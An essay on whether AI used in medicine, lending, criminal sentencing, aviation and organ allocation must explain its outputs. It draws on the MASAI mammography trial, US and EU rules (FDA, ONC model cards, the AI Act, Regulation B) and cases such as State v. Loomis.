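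The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

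| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They narrowly ruled it out, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

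The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. In the safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, AI also cut the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. Hospitals that are short of radiologists could save much of their time without worse results for patients.

Higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that screening prevented more harm. Judging from the published figures, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and about 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or afterwards, or might never have caused trouble. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier could be very valuable, but treating a harmless one harms the patient. Overtreatment was already a concern after the safety analysis, in which the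 AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the control group.

The trial shows that radiologists can safely use a black box in screening when they see only scores and marks. It can't show whether explanations would have helped, because no group received them. It also didn't test what happens if people simply follow the score, because the radiologists looked at the images and overruled most of the AI's strongest warnings. The system flagged 490 exams as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 189.

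### One patient, another hospital, a new version

A trial's main result is an average, but MASAI's safety analysis also gives the number of cancers that screening found at each score level, which is useful for interpreting individual scores.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
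| 10, flagged as extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

*(The last row is part of the one above it.)*

A doctor could tell a woman with a score of 10 that screening found cancer in about one in 14 women with that score. This is more informative than "the system is accurate", and it doesn't require anyone to know how the system works. But the figure is based only on the score, so the trial doesn't show how to combine the score with anything else the doctor knows, such as a lump or an old scar.

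The results may not transfer to another hospital either. One unit in Malmö, with mostly experienced radiologists, read all the exams, which came from one make of mammography machine. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. In a programme where only one radiologist reads each exam, there is no second reading to save, so the AI would serve a different purpose. Kelly and colleagues' threshold worked on one set of data but flagged far too many women in London.

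Hospitals can partly check a model's accuracy on their own patients, but, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, the check can miss a shortcut that also works at their hospital. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. The model could pass a test at any hospital where priests visit the dying, but fail at one where they visit everybody. Someone who saw the list of predictors would spot the problem immediately. A randomised trial is a better safeguard because it measures what happens to patients, but it also covers only the places that take part.

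The comparison with drugs is weakest when an AI system is updated. Aspirin sold in a pharmacy is the same substance that was tested in the trial. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and the trial's final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. Strictly, a new version is a new system, and repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each release isn't feasible.

Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the system on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This would show whether an update had started to miss cancers that the old version found, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Nor would it show whether radiologists had grown more dependent on the system over the years, which Lång and colleagues consider a risk. They conclude that hospitals need to keep monitoring performance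 after adopting such a system. Explanations could help modestly with this. If an update leaves accuracy unchanged but the system's marks move from masses to the edges of the image, somebody should investigate before the next round of results.

### What better evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that research could test. Researchers could compare a readable mammography model with a black box on the same women. In a trial like MASAI, they could add a third group of radiologists who also see reasons for each score, and check whether those radiologists find more cancers or just agree with the AI more often. Hospitals could measure how often doctors reject good advice from an AI because they don't understand it.

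If the third group did exactly as well as the second, there would be no reason, by London's standard, to insist on the explanations. Holm's argument would still apply wherever doctor and patient have to choose between treatments together. It is based on what they need in order to deliberate, so a trial of accuracy could not settle the disagreement between Holm and London.

Babic and colleagues mostly favour validation, but they make an exception for a hypothetical system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, so that the rules for allocating the machines are clear in advance. Like Holm, they accept that something can outweigh accuracy, but they differ from Holm about which decisions this applies to. The public may also weigh accuracy and explanation differently depending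 on the decision. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which people put accuracy first in medical scenarios such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations more in areas such as criminal justice.

The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Rudin wants the developers of a black box to show that no readable model can match it, while London wants those who prefer a less accurate readable model to show that its other benefits justify the lost accuracy. If a black box has done well in trials and nobody has seriously tried to build a readable alternative, doctors could use it under London's rule but not under Rudin's.

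## What are patients owed, and what does health law require?

A patient may have questions about an AI-assisted diagnosis that neither a clinical trial nor an explanation of the model can answer. The law rarely entitles patients to the reasons behind an individual output. Most American and European rules on medical AI instead require information about the system, or a way for a clinician to check its advice.

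### What a patient may want to know

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and provides a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The radiologist can point to the nodule but doesn't know what about it raised the score.

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists other questions that a patient could reasonably ask. (Søren Holm, the coauthor, is a different person from Sune Holm, who named the Validation View.) The table pairs some of the questions with information that would help answer them.

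| Question | Information that would help |
| --- | --- |
| Why do you think I have this disease? | The findings, and the doctor's own reasoning |
| What alternatives did you consider? | The evidence for and against each one |
| Did you follow the AI's advice, and why? | The doctor's account of the decision |
| How good is the AI? Is it racially biased? | Test results, including results for different groups |
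| What information about me does it use? | A list of inputs |
| Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? | The developer's identity and funding |

A heat map helps a little with the first question and hardly at all with the rest. A list of features might also answer part of the question about inputs.

Ploug and Holm borrow the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to supply what the person asking doesn't know. If an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" is true but useless. Similarly, a patient who asks why an ultrasound scan needs a contrast agent may get a lesson on sound waves when they wanted to know which disease the doctors suspect or whether the agent has side effects.

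They discuss three reasons a patient might ask for an explanation. A patient facing a serious decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, so the doctor has to explain how accurate the AI is and why they did or didn't rely on it. A patient who expected a different result will want to know what ruled it out. If the lung patient once had tuberculosis, they might ask why the nodule is cancer and not an old scar. A patient may also suspect that something has gone wrong. Someone who distrusts the developer's commercial motives needs a different answer from someone who doubts that the staff know how to use the system.

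Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all explain individual outputs, so Ploug and Holm overstate one part of their case when they say current methods mostly explain what a system uses in general, rather than why it gave a particular patient a particular output. Their point about surprise is stronger, because a heat map for "cancer" doesn't show what evidence counted against a scar.

Counterfactual explanations come closer to answering a surprised patient's question, which may be why people like them. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal explanations, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. The lung patient, for example, might be told that the same nodule with a smooth edge would have scored 30%. But a patient can be satisfied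 with that explanation without understanding it, and people who are actually waiting for a diagnosis may react differently from the stand-ins.

### Consenting, choosing and contesting

The information a patient needs also depends on what they have to do next. To consent to a biopsy, the lung patient needs to know how likely cancer is, what the biopsy involves and what could happen without it. The model's 87% is useful only if it is calibrated. If 30 of the hospital's last 50 nodules with similar scores turned out to be cancer, the doctor should tell the patient 60%. Neither the doctor nor the patient needs to know how the model calculated its score. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients should be able to distinguish an algorithm's estimate from the clinician's final recommendation.

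Now suppose the biopsy confirms cancer and the patient has to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. The score no longer matters, because the biopsy result has replaced it. Like the breast cancer patient in the earlier example, this patient needs to know the likely results and side effects of each treatment, and should know what any AI ranking of the treatments was based on.

To contest a diagnosis, a patient has to identify a possible error and get someone to reconsider. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who learns that the system relies on the result of a test they have never had. An explanation could expose such a mistake, but they think it will rarely affect a patient's grounds for objecting, which usually don't concern the model's inner workings. They suggest that some patients may need a right to a second opinion. A second opinion would help less if the second doctor consulted the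 same system.

Patients can also dispute a correct diagnosis because of an AI. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced by a chatbot's fluent but wrong explanation, so the doctor has to diagnose them and also talk them out of the chatbot's answer.

Many patients seem to care more about who is in charge than about the reasons for an output. Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how the information on an AI device's label affects patients. Statements about the provider's oversight, regulatory approval, the device's performance and its added value raised the odds of trusting the device and of intending to use it by factors of 1.47 to 1.73. Information about privacy and safety management had less influence. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care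 than providers assumed. Human oversight was the main selling point.

Oversight may reassure patients less if the AI suggests a diagnosis first. In two experiments with imagined consultations, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people trusted a physician's decision less if the AI had already suggested a diagnosis than if it had only supplied extra analyses or images. Some participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, and the experiments on overreliance support that concern.

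### Doctors who must explain what they don't understand

Clinicians usually receive an AI's scores and recommendations without the reasoning behind them. Ankolekar points out that patients may therefore ask clinicians to explain results that the clinicians themselves don't fully understand. Clinicians also have little time to explain. A doctor who has already deferred to the AI may pass on its conclusion as if it were an independent assessment.

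If the patient gets an explanation, it has usually been simplified twice. Ploug and Holm note that the explanation method simplifies the model, and the doctor then simplifies the explanation. They think an honest doctor has to admit that what the patient hears may not accurately reflect how the system works.

More technical detail probably wouldn't help patients. Ankolekar cites estimates that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and research suggesting that too much detail leads patients to defer to the doctor. She proposes that an explanation for patients could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its relevant limitations, and the alternatives. A hospital could check whether patients can answer questions about these points after the appointment.

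For the lung patient, the doctor could say: "The system suggests a biopsy. About 60 in 100 nodules with this score have been cancer at this hospital. It makes more mistakes in people with scarred lungs, like yours. We could also repeat the scan in a few weeks." To say this, the doctor needs error rates for patients with scarred lungs but doesn't need to understand the model's calculations. The doctor can't work out those rates from a score, so somebody has to measure and disclose them.

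### When American software can skip device review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. A law that Congress passed in December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on the exemption, which it issued in final form in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

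1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, as FDA quotes the statute, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to make a decision about an individual patient.

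The first condition excludes every system that reads mammograms, lung scans or photographs of moles, however well its output is explained. This is probably because a doctor can check whether advice follows from a list of findings, but not how software turned pixels into findings. A modern version of MYCIN might qualify if the doctor types in the findings and the program suggests antibiotics, showing the rule behind each suggestion.

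The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition are largely about the system, although the condition itself seems to require reasons. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds that the clinician should get relevant information about the patient, along with what is known and unknown. This would help a doctor notice that a recommendation was made with a test result missing, but it is much less than an accurate account of how much each finding counted.

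The FDA also considers whether a clinician would realistically have time to check the software's output. National Law Review reports that the agency will take into account how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A warning of imminent cardiac arrest, like the one in the Toronto interviews, would probably fail on those grounds, even with a perfect explanation.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the new guidance as an incremental update within the same legal framework. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, one change is that the FDA won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Requiring several options would not obviously stop clinicians from simply accepting the software's answer, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment usually followed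 wrong ranked lists too.

Software that fails a condition of the exemption can still be sold as a device. Its developer usually has to show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't require a reason for each output. American law therefore accepts a clinician's ability to check the advice as a substitute for FDA review. The exemption resembles the Explanation View, while device review is closer to the Validation View, although Babic and colleagues noted that it usually requires no clinical trial.

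### Facts about tools inside health records

Many predictive tools reach doctors through the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for that software. In January, it published a rule that revised the programme's criteria for decision support (ONC, 2024).

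Under those criteria, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to disclose 31 facts about that tool to users since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, which include who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how its developers validated it, how well it performs, and how they will maintain and monitor it. The duty covers tools supplied as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

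These disclosures, which officials call a "model card", could answer several of Ploug and Holm's questions, including those about accuracy and conflicts of interest, but they don't show why a particular patient scored high.

As of early December 2026, the disclosure requirement is still law, but it will end in a few weeks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that on 26 October ONC finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that eliminates the model cards. The rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

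ONC argues that removing unnecessary requirements will free developers to meet providers' specific needs and will increase competition. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back, since it removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 that ONC had proposed. The final rule still removes the model card requirement.

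Hospitals can still demand the same facts when they negotiate a contract, and a large hospital system will probably get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to measure a tool's error rates, so its doctors may find it harder to tell patients how well the tool works.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device falls into this category if device law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale, which it does for most diagnostic software. The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

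Article 13 of the Act covers transparency to "deployers", the organisations that use a system. Developers must make the output interpretable and supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, the input data it needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". So a developer whose system has no such features could comply if deployers can interpret and use the output properly without them.

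Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions explicitly. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a radiologist could override the lung score but had no way to tell when to do so, the system would meet the wording of the override requirement but hardly serve its purpose.

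Ankolekar treats the Act as giving patients a legal basis for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but the right in Article 86 is narrower. It applies to decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, and being a medical device is not enough to put a diagnostic device on that list. The lung patient would therefore probably have no claim, whereas someone placed at the back of an emergency queue by an AI system might. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

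Even then, the hospital owes the patient only an account of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "The system ranked you as non-urgent because of your pulse and temperature, and a nurse confirmed it" might be enough. (Ankolekar notes a similar gap in data-protection law, where having a doctor make the final decision can weaken a patient's claim to an explanation.)

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The digital omnibus amendments moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising the device rules so that these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Existing EU device law requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence of safety and performance, but not a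 reason for each output.

| Rule | What it covers | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US decision-support exemption | Advice to clinicians that doesn't come from analysing images or signals | Ability to check the basis of the advice |
| US device review | Software that reads medical images, among others | Facts about the system, for the regulator |
| US model cards (until HTI-5 takes effect) | Predictive tools supplied with certified record software | Facts about the system, for its users |
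| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems, including most diagnostic devices | Facts about the system, and an output that users can interpret |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The same systems | Ability to monitor, question and override the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Certain decisions based on Annex III systems | Main reasons for one decision |

### How liability may influence the choice of system

If a patient is harmed after a doctor uses AI, malpractice law compares the doctor with a similarly placed physician who had similar resources, as McCradden and Stedman (2024) explain in *Explaining decisions without explainability?* They argue that a doctor can meet this standard without an explanation of the AI's output.

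McCradden and Stedman give the example of an AI system that predicts two patients are equally ready to leave hospital. One lives nearby and has good insurance. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care. If the prediction is wrong, the second patient is in more danger, and a court might expect the doctor to have considered that. No explanation of the prediction would have included this added danger, because it depends on what happens after a mistake. McCradden and Stedman therefore advise doctors to record the reasons for their own decisions.

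*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes interviews with ten physicians, who saw their own clinical judgment as the best way to protect patients and reduce risk. Physicians may have to rely on that judgment, because the Dutch clinicians whom Mingels and Penders studied reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty in AI output.

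Liability could still push doctors towards systems that explain their predictions. A doctor who overrides a correct cancer warning is in a stronger legal position if the record shows that the system had marked an old scar as the suspicious area. If the system gave only a score, the doctor would have to argue that ignoring an accurate system was reasonable.

An explanation can also become evidence against the doctor. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia, but its heat map highlights bone instead of lung. If the doctor accepts the diagnosis and it is wrong, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored the warning. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps like this did not significantly help clinicians avoid being misled by a biased model. A court that asked what a typical physician would have noticed might therefore excuse the mistake. A doctor worried about liability might still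 prefer a system that leaves no such warning on file.

Accuracy may come to matter more than either consideration. McCradden and Stedman cite a 2019 article by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, whose title refers to "tort-induced over-reliance" on machine learning. If a system clearly outperforms doctors, rejecting its advice becomes harder to defend in court, whether or not the system gives reasons. When McCradden and Stedman wrote, courts had not settled the standard of care for using such tools. They thought judges were unlikely to consider only whether the tool was accurate and the doctor followed it.

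A new EU product liability directive will give manufacturers a different incentive. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the injured person shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the product is defective, and it is then up to the manufacturer to rebut the presumption. Rebutting it will be easier for a manufacturer that can reconstruct what drove an output than for one that can offer only average accuracy figures.

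## Why do lending, criminal justice and aviation require different explanations?

Health law mostly requires facts about an AI system, but American lenders must tell borrowers why they were refused. Courts and aviation regulators have other rules. Much of the difference comes from what people can do with an explanation and how long they have. A borrower may have months to correct a wrong credit record, while a pilot may have seconds to decide whether to trust a landing aid.

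### The reasons for refusing a loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, which gives a practical argument for explanations. Rejected applicants benefit from learning that the cause was, say, a recent change of job or too much existing debt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the detailed rules, added in a 2023 circular that notices explaining a denial help to prevent and identify discrimination, and that people can use them to correct lenders' mistakes.

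Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a US lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score doesn't satisfy the law.

A lender might add up points for five factors and approve anyone with at least 200. An applicant who gets 160 would be denied. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for the denial. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

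| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Age of car | 10 | 15 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Income | 60 | 50 | −10 | 55 | −5 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | 40 | 240 | 80 |

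*(Invented figures.)*

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method picks her use of credit and her time in the job, while the second picks her missed payments and her use of credit. This is the baseline problem again, because each shortfall is a Shapley value with its sign reversed in a model that only adds points. The lender could avoid the discrepancy by listing all four shortfalls. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

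The rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, so the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Listing what lowered her credit bureau score isn't enough, because the lender must give the reasons for the refusal itself.

The notice can still give her very little information. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can just list "length of employment". She also doesn't learn what would have been enough to pass. If she raised her scores on both factors the first method identifies to the averages of people who barely passed, she would gain 35 points and still fail, with a total of 195.

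Both methods suit a scorecard, where every factor has its own points. A lender that uses a black-box model has to estimate what each factor contributed, probably with a post hoc method such as SHAP. If the estimate is wrong, the notice breaks the rule, but the applicant is unlikely to find out.

### What has changed in American credit law

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give accurate reasons for their decisions. A 2023 circular made a similar point about AI and the agency's sample forms. The agency has since withdrawn both. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular among the withdrawn guidance, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

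The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, not the circulars. According to a library summary of CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice doesn't question the documents' conclusions. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* explains that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The version of CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that took effect on 21 July 2026 still contains the instructions for choosing reasons.

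The July amendments weakened a different protection. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that they eliminate the "effects test", also called disparate impact, which could make a lender liable for a policy that unintentionally harmed a group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a statistical tool for weeding out unintended bias. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

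Individual notices can't replace those statistics. One woman's letter may accurately list her time in her current job, but it takes thousands of applications to find out whether that factor mostly excludes women who have taken time off to raise children.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A complete list of data makes it easier for borrowers to find a mistake than a list of four reasons does, but harder to tell which data mattered to the decision.

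### A €10 phone contract

Under European law, people come closer to learning what would have been enough. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

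The Court of Justice had already held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The ruling dealt with one way of avoiding the question, in which the credit agency could argue that it only calculates the score and the phone company that it only reads it.

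The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in the Austrian case, C-203/22. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. The invented American applicant, for example, might be told, "With no missed payments, you would have had 205 points and got the loan."

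Under the judgment, neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Administrative Court of Vienna had held that the customer should get at least the data behind each factor and the formula for the score. The formula would help an expert she hired to contest the result, but probably not the customer herself.

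If the agency claims that its method is a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### COMPAS and the secret weights

Eric Loomis faced prison in Wisconsin and got less information than that. Prosecutors connected him with a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses criminal records and a questionnaire to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

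In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score used at his sentencing without knowing how the program had calculated it. The program's maker treated its weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

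The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too high. The court therefore accepted the judge's reasons as a substitute for the program's, much as McCradden and Stedman advise doctors to record their own reasons. The judge's reasons are an adequate substitute only if the score didn't influence the judge's view of everything else, which the experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt.

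Checking the inputs isn't always enough. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record whom a parole board turned down after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in his questionnaire, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score because he didn't know how the answers were weighted.

COMPAS was kept secret for commercial rather than technical reasons, so it may not be a black box. The secrecy also seems to have added little accuracy. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. London's case for unexplained models therefore doesn't apply to COMPAS.

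The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the ruling in place, but some lawmakers have since required more disclosure. In 2019, Idaho barred the makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to withhold information in a criminal case, and gave defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores. The federal government has published the point values in PATTERN, the tool it uses to assess the risk that its prisoners will reoffend. A defendant's right to an explanation therefore depends on the tool and the jurisdiction.

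### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

In aviation, different people need explanations at different times. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates "operational explainability", which serves the crew and other users while a system is running, from the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or after a flight.

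Developers should decide which outputs to explain to the crew, in how much detail and when, taking into account how urgent the situation is. The explanation should help the crew judge whether the output is appropriate. If a passenger falls ill and a system suggests diverting to another airport, the crew may have several minutes to decide. The display could show that the nearest airport has fog and the next has a hospital close by, with more detail on request. If a camera system is guiding the plane in the last few seconds before landing, the crew has time for little more than a warning that the image is outside the conditions the system was tested for.

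Certifiers need evidence about the whole system, such as how it behaves across all the weather and runways it is meant to handle. Investigators need to reconstruct one event, so EASA wants systems to record the data needed to explain their behaviour afterwards. After an accident, investigators could run the same software on the recorded images and alter them one at a time to find what caused the error. This could take months and fill hundreds of pages, which is acceptable in an investigation but unworkable in a cockpit.

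The concept paper is guidance and not binding law. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on it.

A hospital could keep similar records. If it stored the software version, images and marks for each mammogram, it could investigate a missed cancer in the same way, even if the radiologist had seen only a score.

### Sharing out organs

Giving a donated liver to one patient means another can't have it, whereas an accurate diagnosis for one patient doesn't usually make another worse off. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept London's view that accuracy matters a great deal in allocating organs, since it helps get the most benefit from each one. But they argue that fairness also depends on the procedure. A patient who loses out should be able to find out how the choice was made and hold someone accountable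 for it, and an unexplained algorithm makes that difficult. Babic and colleagues made a similar exception for dialysis machines.

An invented case shows what accuracy leaves open. Two patients need the same liver, and a model predicts perfectly how long each would live.

| Patient | Years with the liver | Years without it | Years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 8 |

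Patient A should get the liver if the aim is the longest survival after a transplant, but patient B should get it if the aim is to add the most years of life or to help whoever would die soonest. Better predictions could not settle which aim to choose. If A asks why B got the liver, A first needs to know the rule for choosing between patients, which a hospital can publish before anyone uses the model.

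This suggests a compromise in which a black box predicts survival and a public rule determines how the predictions are used. I think this would answer much, but not all, of Rueda and colleagues' objection. Poorer patients might die sooner after a transplant because they miss follow-up appointments. An accurate model would then predict shorter survival for them, and a rule that looked neutral would rank them lower. A hospital could detect the pattern by comparing groups, but a patient who now has reliable transport to the clinic would still need to know that missed appointments had lowered their predicted survival.

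### Ending treatment

Doctors sometimes judge that further treatment is futile and propose to withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "futile". The treatment may be very unlikely to work, or it may work but leave the patient with a quality of life they would not accept. Doctors also sometimes tell families that nothing can be done when the main problem is that treatment costs too much.

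A family needs to know which of these the doctors mean, because each calls for a different reply. If the issue is a low chance of survival, the family could dispute it by asking for another prognosis. If the issue is quality of life, the family may know more than the doctors about what the patient would want. However, Prince and colleagues cite research in which families and other representatives misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. If the issue is cost, the family could ask whether other patients get the same treatment.

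Even the first meaning involves a value judgement. A model might estimate a 1% chance of recovery, but it can't determine whether 1% is too low to continue when the alternative is certain death.

The estimate itself is also hard to test. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 2% chance of survival. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of them, who all die, and continue it for the other ten, of whom two survive. The model looks perfectly calibrated because two of the 100 patients survived, even though 20% of those who stayed on treatment did. Those ten may have been healthier than the rest, so 20% is probably too high for the other 90, but nobody can now find out how many of them would have survived with treatment. Prince and colleagues warn that AI could make such self-fulfilling predictions worse if developers train it on records of such cases.

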